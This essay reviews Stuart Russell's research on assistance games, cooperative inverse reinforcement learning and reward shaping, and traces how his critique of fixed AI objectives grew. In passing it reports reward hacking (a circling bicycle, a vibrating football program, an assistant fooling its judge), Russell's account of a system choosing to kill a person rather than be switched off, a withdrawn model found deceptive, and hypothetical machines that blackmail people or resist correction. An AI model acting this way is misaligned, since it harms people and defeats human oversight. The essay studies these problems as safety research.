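*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), which Russell co-wrote, adds that RLHF usually rates one reply at a time, which discourages questions. Asking the visitor about drinks was worth 9 points, compared with 4 for serving coffee straight away. But an annotator who sees only "Tea or coffee?" is rating a reply that hasn't helped anybody yet. If the annotator gives it 2 points, the assistant learns to serve coffee without asking.

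Chatbots do ask questions, and training can encourage this if the reward model gives a question a high score when a request is vague. The chatbot then treats the user's wishes as one more unknown fact about the world, like the location of a cup. This training does not make it uncertain whether the reward model was right.

A designer could preserve some of that uncertainty by fitting several reward models and lowering an answer's score when they disagree. Suppose three models give one answer 9, 9 and −3 points, and all three give another answer 4. The first answer has the higher average, but the second has the better worst case, so a cautious designer would train the chatbot to prefer the second. The lava robot shows the same caution, but here the designer applies it before release. If the chatbot is then released without the reward models, nothing a user says can change how much weight each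 model gets.

### From two recipes to 10^400 houses

In an assistance game, the machine keeps its probability distribution over objectives while it acts, but this requires a way to solve the game. With three actions and ten possible values of θ, the 2016 method had to consider 59,049 rules for the human at every step, each assigning an action to every value of θ. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) found a way to avoid enumerating these rules.

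Value iteration works backwards, so at each step the planner already has the robot's response to anything the human might do. The human knows θ. For each θ, the planner can therefore calculate her best action directly. If σ is the robot's plan, a^R is its next action and σ(a^H) is how the plan continues after the human does a^H, the value of the plan is

V_σ(s, θ) = R(s, θ) + γ max Σ T(s, a^H, a^R, s′) V_σ(a^H)(s′, θ),

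where the maximum is over her actions a^H and the sum is over next states s′. Replacing the maximum with an average, weighted by how likely she is to take each action, allows for human mistakes. The saving in the example is a factor of 59,049.

They tested the method on a kitchen task in which the human wants one of several dishes and the robot doesn't know which. With two ingredients, the solving times in seconds were:

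| Possible recipes | 2016 method | 2018 method |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 394.5 | 0.11 |
| 4 | Ran out of memory | 0.16 |
| 6 | Ran out of memory | 0.31 |

In some solutions, the human taught the robot in odd ways. In one version, both sandwiches and soup need meat and bread, but only soup needs tomatoes. A human who wants soup starts with tomatoes. One who wants a sandwich does nothing on her first turn, and the robot infers that she wants a sandwich because she would have started with tomatoes if she had wanted soup.

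The robot depended on the human signalling in this way. They made the right dish more than 90% of the time when she did. If she simply cooked, they succeeded about 70% of the time when she was rational and 40% when she made mistakes. Malik and colleagues said they were still far from solving the problem in the real world.

Laidlaw and colleagues tried something much larger. In the video game Minecraft, a player builds a house out of blocks. The player can see the plan of the house, but the assistant can't. There are more than 10^400 possible houses, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 goals. Placing or removing a block scores 1 point if it brings the house closer to the plan and loses 1 if it doesn't. (The printed formula for the reward has its sign reversed, so a robot that took it literally would build anything but the house.)

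Laidlaw and colleagues began with PPO, a standard algorithm that learns from the score by trial and error. It learned to do almost nothing, because most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong. One change that helped it build a little more was counting only the points from the assistant's own blocks. They warn that this could be dangerous, since the assistant might then gain by stopping the human from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

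Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, adapts AlphaZero, which searches ahead through possible moves. That search requires known rules and a definition of winning. An assistant has to act without being told what the human will do next or what she wants, so AssistanceZero trains a neural network to predict both from everything that has happened so far. The network predicts the goal by giving a probability for each of ten block types at each of 1,100 positions, which takes 11,000 numbers instead of a list of all 10^400 houses.

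If a block is right with probability p, placing it scores p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 points on average, which is positive only when p is above one half. The assistant can therefore dig the foundations early, when it knows little about the house, and leave the decorations until it knows more. Its search also simulates the human's next moves and how its predictions would change in response, so it can account for what it might learn by waiting.

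These are the results with a simulated human and houses that the assistant had not seen in training.

| Assistant | House completed | Human's building actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0% |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

Once the assistant was trained, Laidlaw and colleagues turned off the search and let the network choose each action directly. The assistant did just as well, but a version without memory of earlier moves contributed nothing. The assistant doesn't seem to need an explicit distribution over houses while it builds, as long as it was trained under uncertainty and can remember the evidence.

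The assistants' performance also depended on how the human was simulated. Models that assumed people build almost optimally predicted real players badly and produced the worst assistants. The best models combined planning with imitation of five people recorded over 18 sessions.

Sixteen people then each built a house alone, with AssistanceZero, with an expert human helper, and with an assistant trained to imitate such a helper. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the human's at 4.0 and the imitator's at 1.7. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone.

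The imitator represents the stage of chatbot training before RLHF, and it learned from only nine sessions with an expert. Laidlaw and colleagues did not test full RLHF, partly because single moves, such as a step to the left, are hard to rate. Much of the success is due to the algorithm rather than the assistance game, since a different algorithm, PPO, failed to solve the same game.

The study measured how much the assistant helped players, not whether it deferred to them. Players had no off switch for the assistant, and the nearest equivalent was correcting it. In one case, the assistant built the walls too high, the player broke one of the extra blocks, and the assistant removed the rest.

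### Assistants that don't keep a belief

The July 2026 algorithms of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues achieve their 63% guarantee with an assistant that has no beliefs about what the human wants. For each action the human might take, the assistant keeps a separate record of how well its responses have scored. If Alice taps her cup, it chooses a drink based on what scored well after earlier taps. It needs to know only which actions it can take and the score after each round, whereas the robot in CIRL has no such score to learn from.

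The human does the hard planning. With ten possible preferences and three actions for each player, there are about 1.6 million pairs of policies. Her algorithm avoids searching them all by treating the assistant's policy as a set of paired actions, from which she picks the pair that suits her that day. Adding a pair helps less when the set is already large, and these diminishing returns make the guarantee possible.

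The guarantee allows Alice's preferences to change from round to round, but not in response to how the game has gone, so it wouldn't cover an assistant that gradually changed her taste in drinks. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that learning faces fundamental limits when preferences react in this way. They leave open the case CIRL originally described, a long game with one unchanging preference.

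The robot in Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's block-building game, also from July 2026, does start with a distribution over goals, but it becomes certain of the goal after one human move. In the games their theorem covers, every goal has its own signal, so the robot identifies the goal at once and helps as if it had known it all along.

The human needs at least as many actions as there are goals; otherwise some goals must share a signal. Minecraft offers about 20,000 actions, far too few for 10^400 houses. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave games with shared signals to later work, and they tested the method only in simulation, on two shapes. They call the robot corrigible because a person can steer it to either shape whatever it believed beforehand. But their solution assumes a perfectly rational human. If she misplaced the first block in a longer game, the robot would be certain of the wrong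 shape, and Bayes' rule could not raise the probability of the right one above zero.

### Is it worth the trouble?

Lawrence Chan, first author on the paper about a human who is still learning what she likes, concluded in an April 2026 review of that work that assistance games had never caught on widely. In the review, *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper*, Chan describes the paper's model as probably the simplest assistance game of its kind. Even in that model, the robot needed a distribution over the human's own distribution over rewards. The usual solvers couldn't handle this, so Chan trained a neural network to track it implicitly.

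By 2022, the default in AI was to train a reward model on people's preferences and optimise a neural network against it. Chan calls this a much cruder version of the idea, with no human acting alongside the machine. Chan thinks assistance games were too hard to apply to large models and complicated settings, and not very fruitful as theory.

Laidlaw and colleagues agree that researchers had largely dismissed assistance games for complicated problems, but they think the obstacles can be overcome. Their Minecraft assistant is good evidence that Chan was too pessimistic about complicated settings. It is weaker evidence about large language models, because a house has an exact plan to score against and most requests to a chatbot don't. The overlap in authorship supports Chan's point about the lack of traction, since Russell co-wrote the 2018 and 2025 papers and one of the two from July 2026,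 and Fernández Fisac, who co-wrote the other, also co-wrote the 2018 paper.

Laidlaw and colleagues sketch how to train a language model in the same way. One model would play a user with a hidden task, the assistant would talk to it for as many turns as necessary, and another model would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. The assistant would gain by asking about anything the user had left out. For programming, the hidden task could be a set of tests, so the assistant would have a reason to look for bugs that the user would never notice.

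The proposal addresses the problem of rating one reply at a time. But the judge's verdict would be a fixed objective, and an assistant that could fool the judge would have an incentive to do so, just as a chatbot has an incentive to fool its annotators. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the incentive to be weaker because the judge would know the real task.

### Russell on language models

Russell's recent criticism of language models is partly about where their goals come from. He told Sinha, in *AI was trained to imitate humans. It has learnt the survival instinct*, that systems trained to imitate people are acquiring human-like objectives, "not to further the objectives of human beings but for themselves". As evidence, he cited laboratory tests in which, he said, a system chose to kill a person rather than switch itself off. This is the same problem as the robot that wants Alice's coffee for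 itself. It differs from Alice's mistake with the lava because no designer wrote the goal down.

In ERR Novaator's *TI pioneer*, an interview in Estonian, he also complained that chatbots flatter people because training teaches them to please the user, even with a false answer. His remedy was a machine that is never fully certain of its objective and follows the interests of humanity as a whole when it lacks knowledge. Such a machine would treat a user's approval as evidence of having helped, so it would gain nothing by winning approval with a falsehood. In the same interview, he called for a cryptographic shutdown code that a model could neither break nor remove when copying itself. Such a code would work even if the model were certain of its objective.

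In autumn 2026, OpenAI scrapped a model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra, after tests showed that it was deceptive and misaligned in other ways. "I think it's about time," Russell told The Information in *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. According to InternetUA's Ukrainian account of the interview, *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), he regrets introducing the term "alignment" in this sense in 2014. He believes it has led people to think that the only solution is a machine that knows exactly what we want, which he considers unattainable. If he is right, a machine that ends its training certain of one objective will have an objective that is at least slightly wrong.

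Anthropic gives a related reason for deference in the constitution it published in January 2026 and uses to train its Claude models. It wants Claude to generally put safety first when its aims conflict, which includes not undermining appropriate human oversight, because current models may be mistaken or have flawed values. The robot in the off-switch game also defers to the human because it may be wrong about what is good, but it stops deferring once it is confident enough. Anthropic tries to train the priority into Claude rather than derive it from a belief over rewards. If the training works, Claude should keep accepting oversight even when it is confident it is right. No theorem guarantees this, and it depends on how well the training carries over to situations Anthropic didn't foresee.

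## How much of the later critique Russell's earlier work contained

Russell warned before language models existed that a machine certain of its objective will have one that is at least slightly wrong, but some parts of his critique are much older than others. He and Norvig wrote in their 1995 textbook that a machine may do exactly what its designer asked for and still not do what the designer wanted, but they did not suggest in the chapter on agents that a machine should be uncertain about its objective.

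The later critique combines six claims:

- People find it hard to specify an objective completely and correctly.
- Behaviour is evidence about objectives.
- That evidence leaves many candidates.
- A capable machine with a wrong objective is dangerous and will resist correction.
- A machine should be uncertain of its own objective.
- This uncertainty makes the machine defer to people.

Anyone who knows Russell's later claims will find hints of them throughout his earlier texts, so we have to separate what he wrote at the time from what a later reader can infer.

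### The vacuum cleaner and the taxi

In *Intelligent Agents*, the second chapter of their textbook's first edition, Russell and Norvig (1995) considered an agent that vacuums a dirty floor and suggested scoring it by the amount of dirt it cleans up in an eight-hour shift. In a footnote, they warned that "you often get what you ask for". A clever agent would bring in a load of dirt each morning, clean it up quickly and get a good score. The designer really wants to measure how clean the floor is, but weighing the dirt is easier.

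Apart from the footnote, the chapter mostly takes the measure as given. The measure has to be "imposed by some authority", because an agent asked to rate itself might delude itself. It is also not part of the agent's basic program. Russell and Norvig pointed out that an agent can often do well without explicit knowledge of the measure, as a calculator does when it finds a square root. In a 2020 interview, Russell made the same observation as a criticism, saying that a trained agent with no representation of its objective can't consider whether the objective is wrong.

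One of the 1995 examples does have to learn what people want. It is a program that scans online news for its customers and needs to find out which items would interest each of them. In the third edition (2010), the program also sells advertising space. Neither version comes with a warning, but the 2010 version resembles the social media algorithms that Russell criticized in 2019 for changing their users to get more clicks.

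Measures like the one in the footnote are harmless in a simple enough simulation. In *The Vacuum World*, a program for a University of Washington course, an agent earns 100 points for each piece of dirt it vacuums, loses 1 for each step and loses 1,000 if it doesn't return home. The score is a reasonable guide to how well the agent cleans, as long as it can't fetch more dirt.

Russell and Norvig moved the warning into the main text for the second edition (2003) and kept it there in the third, again in the chapter *Intelligent Agents*. In the new version, the agent can dump the dirt it has collected on the floor and clean it up again, instead of having to fetch more from elsewhere. They also added a general rule that designers should base a measure on "what one actually wants in the environment" rather than on how they think the agent should behave. For the vacuum cleaner, this could mean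 awarding a point for each clean square at each step.

Russell and Norvig noticed that even this leaves open which of two cleaners is better. Suppose one keeps seven squares in ten clean all day, while the other cleans all ten but then takes such long breaks that its average is also seven. They called the choice between them a deep philosophical question and left it as an exercise for the reader.

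The rule is good advice only for a designer who can state what they want. In the third edition, Russell and Norvig still advised that the first step in designing an agent must always be to specify its task as fully as possible. They specified the task of an automated taxi, whose trips should be safe, fast, legal, comfortable and profitable, and noted that some of these goals conflict and so require trade-offs.

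In the fourth edition, published in 2020, Russell and Norvig used a self-driving car to argue nearly the opposite. A car whose only goal was safety would stay in the garage. Once it leaves, somebody has to decide how much risk it should take to make progress, how much it may annoy other drivers, and how gently it should brake for its passenger's comfort. They thought these questions were hard to answer in advance. Driving had not become much harder to describe in ten years, so the main change was in the conclusion they drew from it.

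### "What If We Do Succeed?"

The first edition ended with a section under this title. In *Human Compatible*, Russell traces the question to David Lodge's novel *Small World*, in which a young literary theorist asks a panel of eminent critics what follows if everyone agrees with them. The panellists have been too busy arguing to consider it. Russell thought someone could ask the leading figures in AI a similar question, since they wanted to build machines at least as intelligent as humans but had hardly considered what would happen if they succeeded. By his own account, the 1995 section mentioned good and bad outcomes and reached no firm conclusion.

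In *Philosophical Foundations*, the second edition lists six risks of developing AI, the last of which is that success "might mean the end of the human race". Russell and Norvig's discussion of that risk was mostly reassuring. They thought that robots designed to adopt their owners' goals would probably serve people and not conquer them, because nobody needed to build in the aggression that natural selection had given humans. They treated hostility as the danger and the adoption of an owner's goals as something designers could manage. Russell's later critique places the danger in the adoption of goals, since even a machine with no hostility could do great harm if it adopted them incorrectly.

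The third edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* comes much closer to the later critique. It discusses the end of the human race in three and a half of its more than 1,100 pages, and MIRI's *Russell and Norvig on Friendly AI* quotes several passages. Russell and Norvig wrote that specifying the right utility function is "not so easy". They gave the example of a machine that tries to minimise human suffering. Its best decision is to kill everyone as soon as possible, because people always find a way to suffer.

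This follows from ordinary discounting. Suppose the machine loses a point for each unit of suffering, and its discount factor is 0.9 a year. If people suffer one unit a year indefinitely, the total is −10. If killing everyone at once causes 5 units of suffering and none afterwards, the total is −5, so the machine prefers to kill everyone.

Russell and Norvig thought the most serious risk was that a machine would learn its way into unintended behaviour, not that its objective would be badly specified. They also summarised Yudkowsky's 2008 argument that designers should allow for flaws in their own designs and for changes in the machine. They wrote that a program can't have a static utility function, because circumstances and our desired responses to them change. They gave the example of a powerful machine built in 1800 with the morals of the time, which would now be fighting to bring back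 slavery.

The passage differs from Russell's later argument for objective uncertainty because the designers, rather than the machine, are in doubt. Its remedy is a system of checks and balances with utility functions that remain friendly as they change, but a machine could remain certain of its utility function even if that function changed every year. It is also unclear whose argument the passage gives. One commenter on *AGI and Friendly AI in the dominant AI textbook* doubted that Yudkowsky had proposed checks and balances, and thought that Russell and Norvig had either misunderstood him or disagreed with him without saying so.

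The third edition attributed to Omohundro the idea that even a chess program could be a danger, but in the introduction to the fourth, Russell and Norvig made the case themselves. They wrote that a sufficiently intelligent chess program might blackmail its opponent, or bribe the audience to rustle during the opponent's thinking time, as a logical consequence of having winning as its only objective. They explained that the problem had long seemed minor because designers can reset a system in a laboratory or simulator, correct its objective and try again.

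### Optimising a given utility

Russell's main theoretical work of the 1990s was about a different weakness of the standard account of rationality. A perfectly rational machine always chooses the best action, but no real computer can work out the best action in the time available. In *Do the Right Thing* (1991), Russell and Eric Wefald treated each piece of computation as an action, and weighed the time it would take against how much it was expected to improve the decision. They used this method to choose which moves to analyze further in the board game Othello.

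The 1991 machine can be unsure how good its own options are. The plan to reorganise Alice's kitchen, for example, averages 10 points if the robot goes ahead and 18 if it can find out the plan's value first. If finding out takes a calculation that lowers the score by 1 point, the robot still averages 17 by calculating first. The same arithmetic made it worthwhile to wait for a rational Alice at the off switch. But the 1991 machine can resolve its uncertainty by itself, because it has a utility function and just hasn't finished working out what the function implies.

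Russell and Devika Subramanian gave a general definition in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), and Russell defended it in *Rationality and Intelligence* (1997) as a better goal for the field than perfect rationality. For a machine M, let L_M be the set of programs it can run. The **bounded-optimal** program is

l* = argmax V(l, M, E, U), for l in L_M,

where V is the expected value of running program l on M in the environments E, according to the utility function U.

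Russell and Subramanian illustrated the idea with a mail-sorting machine. Suppose a letter passes every two seconds. A quick program reads an address in one second and is right 90% of the time, while a careful one takes three seconds and is right 99% of the time. A correctly sorted letter scores 1 point, a wrongly sorted one −1, and an unsorted one 0. The quick program then averages 0.8 points per letter, and the careful one scores 0 because it never finishes in time. If a wrongly sorted letter scores −10 instead, the quick program averages −0.1, and letting every letter pass would be better.

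The definition doesn't determine whether the right penalty is 1 or 10. Russell was questioning the assumption of unlimited computation, but he kept the other large assumption, that somebody can supply U.

The formula gives some support to the view that Russell's work was continuous, because it doesn't require the machine to know U. If U is unknown and the environment contains a person whose behaviour gives clues about it, the best program is one that learns from the person. This is very nearly the robot's role in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. The formal change is small, but these papers focus on the limits on computation rather than on where U comes from.

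### The bicycle that rode in circles

In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm were training a simulated bicycle to ride to a goal. They rewarded it for moving towards the goal but didn't penalise it for moving away, so it rode around its starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, earning a reward whenever it headed towards the goal.

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell took up this case in a 1999 paper on **reward shaping**, which means adding bonuses to help a machine learn faster. They also described a football-playing program that earned a bonus for touching the ball, because possession matters in the game. The program learned to stay beside the ball and vibrate, touching it as often as possible.

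Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, presents the paper with a much smaller bicycle problem, in which four positions in a row are followed by the goal. Each move between positions loses 1 point and reaching the goal earns 100, so riding straight there scores 97. If each move forward between positions also earns a bonus of 3 points, riding straight to the goal scores 106. But going one position forward and one back scores 2 − 1 = 1, and the bicycle can repeat this forever.

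The solution is to assign each position a number, called its potential, and give the bicycle a bonus equal to the change in potential. If the four potentials are 0, 3, 6 and 9, a move forward still earns a bonus of 3, but a move back now loses 3. Going forward and back then scores 2 − 4 = −2, the same as without a bonus. Course slides from Brown University (2024) state the intuition as a rule that the bonuses around any cycle should add up to zero.

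With a discount factor γ, Ng, Harada and Russell's bonus for moving from state s to state s′ is

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where Φ is any function that gives each state a potential. Their theorem is that adding F to the reward function leaves the optimal policies exactly as they were. To prove it for a γ below 1 and finitely many states, add up the discounted bonuses along any path s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on:

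[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀).

Every potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they all cancel, and discounting shrinks whatever is left at the far end to nothing. The total depends only on where the agent starts. So for every policy,

V′(s) = V(s) − Φ(s),

where V′ is the value with the bonuses and V the value without them. Subtracting the same number from the value of every policy can't change which is best. A policy that is nearly optimal with the bonuses is also equally close to optimal without them.

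They also proved a converse. If a bonus doesn't have this form, it changes the best policy in some environment with some original reward. A designer who doesn't know the environment in advance can therefore be sure that a bonus will preserve the best policy only if it is a difference in potential.

The bonuses were meant to speed up learning. If Φ(s) equals the best value obtainable from s, the values left to learn are all zero. A rough estimate of that value also helps. In one experiment, a learner crossed a grid from corner to corner, losing a point per step, and each move went the intended way about 80% of the time. Ng, Harada and Russell used minus the distance to the goal, divided by 0.8, as the potential, so a square 18 steps away had a potential of −22.5. Learning was faster with these bonuses, and also with bonuses half the size.

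The theorem also fixes the reward for the textbook's vacuum cleaner. If the potential is minus the number of dirty squares, then without discounting the vacuum cleaner gains a point for cleaning a square and loses a point for dumping dirt on one, so repeating the two earns nothing. This example is our inference and does not appear in the paper.

The shaping paper gives the clearest technical account in Russell's work before 2013 of machines exploiting a mistaken reward. It distinguishes what the designer wants from what the machine receives, which is the key distinction in his later critique. But the paper assumes that the designer's original reward is correct, and its theorem is about how to add other rewards without changing which behavior is best. The paper also doesn't suggest that a mistaken reward is dangerous. When a simulated bicycle rides in circles, its designers lose some computer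 time and can change the bonus and run the simulation again.

The shaping theorem also implies that rewards are ambiguous, since someone who sees only the optimal policy can't tell the original reward from the shaped one. Skalse and colleagues used it this way when they extended it to describe every change to the reward that preserves optimal policies. Ng and Russell's argument in 2000 was separate, because they considered rewards that depend only on the current state, whereas a shaping bonus also depends on the next state.

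### Claim by claim

These are the earliest texts by Russell, alone or with others, that clearly state each claim. The claim about danger has two rows because he stated its two halves several years apart.

| Claim | Text | What it contains | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives are hard to specify | Textbook, first edition, 1995 | "you often get what you ask for" | Stated in a footnote, for a simple case |
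| Behaviour is evidence about objectives | Abstract on learning agents, 1998 | Inferring a reward from behaviour "in a variety of circumstances" | Stated, about the objective of an observed agent |
| The evidence leaves many candidates | Paper with Ng, 2000 | "degeneracy" | Stated and proved; Cao and colleagues credit the 1998 abstract with the observation |
| A wrong objective is dangerous | Textbook, third edition, 2010 | "no humans, no suffering" | Stated, alongside arguments from other people |
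| The machine will resist correction | Comment for Edge, November 2014 | A capable machine would try to preserve itself | Close to stated; before this, a reader could only infer it |
| A machine should be uncertain of its own objective | Slides, January 2015 | "Cooperative IRL" with a broad prior | Stated; absent from the earlier technical work |
| Uncertainty produces deference | The off-switch game, 2016 | A non-negative incentive to wait | Proved for a rational human |

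A reader in 1995 could have worked out that a machine would resist being switched off, since it earns no more reward once it is off. The third edition cites a 2008 paper in which Omohundro makes a similar argument, but the passages about chess and theorem-proving describe machines taking resources, not resisting correction. Russell may not have noticed that this resistance followed from the theory, so the point belongs with the inferences.

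Russell's paper with Ng is the earlier text that comes closest to the claim that a machine should be uncertain of its own objective. They wrote that a designer may have only a rough idea which reward would produce desirable behaviour, and they wanted machines that learn a task by watching an expert. But they offered IRL as a way to obtain a reward function for the machine to optimise. They also repeated reinforcement learning's founding assumption that a reward function is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Russell later came to think that no such definition would be complete.

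One idea behind the claim about deference also dates from 1995. Russell and Norvig wrote in the first edition that acting to obtain useful information is an important part of rationality. Their medical diagnosis program asks patients about their symptoms, but its goals, a healthy patient and low costs, are fixed beforehand. The off-switch theorem applies the same principle to a decision that reveals what someone wants.

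Russell and Norvig overstate this result in the fourth edition, where they treat uncertainty about what the human wants as necessary and sufficient for a machine to gain by letting people turn it off. It isn't sufficient, because an uncertain machine can lose by letting the human turn it off if the human makes mistakes.

### People who arrived by other routes

Some of the ideas missing from Russell's early work were already in print elsewhere. In 1960, Norbert Wiener warned about the purpose we put into machines "with whose operation we cannot interfere effectively". He had identified both the problem of specifying a purpose and the reason a mistake might be permanent. He advised being quite sure of the purpose, an approach Russell later abandoned.

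In 2000, the same year as Ng and Russell's paper, Urszula Chajewska, Daphne Koller and Ronald Parr approached the subject through medical decisions. In *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, they treated a patient's utility function as a random variable, with a prior based on earlier patients' preferences. Their program chose the questions that would most improve its recommendation and stopped when further questions weren't worth asking. Parr had written one of the papers on hierarchical learning that Russell cited in 1998, so this work was not far from Russell's own.

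Two years later, Craig Boutilier formulated the same problem as a POMDP whose hidden state is the user's utility function. The program can ask a question or make a decision, and it plans several questions ahead. The robot that asks a visitor whether they want coffee or tea is a one-question case of this model. Boutilier's program consults the user because it is uncertain about the objective it serves, but the model doesn't include the possibility of the program being switched off.

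In 2007, Fern, Natarajan and colleagues published a first version of the 2014 helper model described earlier. Their helper infers a person's goal from what they do and assists them as they go along, so it doesn't need to ask questions.

Yudkowsky came closest to the whole argument, though without the mathematics. In *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), he proposed that a machine should treat its goals as uncertain approximations to something outside itself, and its programmers' statements as evidence about what that something is. Such a machine would have a reason to accept correction, because correction would help it do what it was already trying to do. His 2022 objection to Russell, that the machine loses this reason once it has finished learning, applies equally to this 2001 proposal.

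Daniel Dewey gave a formal version in *Learning What to Value* (2011). Dewey argued that a reinforcement learner will pursue its reward signal whether or not that achieves what people intended. Dewey instead proposed an agent that has a pool of possible utility functions, assigns each a probability based on everything it has observed, and chooses the action with the highest expected utility across the pool. Dewey left designers to decide what should count as evidence for one function over another, and IRL is one possible answer.

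By 2011, people other than Russell had published the idea of a machine uncertain about its own objective at least four times, in two groups of writings with little in common. Chajewska, Boutilier and their colleagues had worked out methods for building better advisers. Yudkowsky and Dewey were worried about very capable machines but had no model of a person the machine could learn from.

### Continuity, or a break around 2013?

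On one reading, Russell was working towards the critique for twenty years. In a 1995 book, he asked what would happen if AI succeeded and warned that designers get what they ask for. He studied machines that exploit their rewards in 1999 and helped to prove in 2000 that behaviour doesn't determine a reward. In 2016, he and his co-authors returned to the vacuum cleaner example to introduce cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.

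On the other reading, he broke with the fixed-objective model in about 2013. Russell writes that by then he had become convinced that the consequences of success in AI were possibly the most important question facing humanity. MIRI notes that he organised a panel on the impact of AI at that summer's International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence. A few months later he gave a talk in Dulwich, which he describes as the first time he tried out his ideas in public.

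The dates don't quite fit either reading. Four of the table's seven claims date from 2010 or earlier and three from November 2014 or later, leaving a gap around 2013. By Russell's own account, his view of how much the question mattered changed that year. He developed his proposal for addressing it between 2014 and 2016.

The 2010 textbook also makes a sudden conversion less likely. Three years before Russell says he was convinced, it described a machine that wipes out humanity because its utility function was badly chosen. In *Human Compatible*, he says the people worrying about superhuman AI by then were mostly outsiders, and the textbook's citations of Yudkowsky and Omohundro support this. Because the textbook has two authors, we can't tell from it how seriously Russell himself took the passage.

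The best evidence against continuity is Russell's account of his 2014 conversation with Bostrom, when "the two things came together". If he had posed the IRL problem in 1998 as a way to keep machines under control, there would have been nothing to bring together sixteen years later. Although people tend to remember their ideas as having turning points, the papers of 1998 and 2000 support his account. They present IRL as a way to understand natural behaviour and learn from experts, not as a way to control machines.

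The case for continuity between Russell's earlier and later work is much stronger for the mathematics. He already had POMDPs, the value of information and a proof of reward ambiguity, which may explain how he and his colleagues got from an idea on the Metro to a theorem about off switches in under three years. But almost everyone working on decision-making under uncertainty had most of the same tools. If having them meant that Russell's early work implicitly contained the later critique, then so did the work of dozens of other researchers, and Boutilier would have a better claim to it than Russell. In 2020, Russell and Norvig acknowledged that almost all the technical material in their textbook still belonged to the old model.
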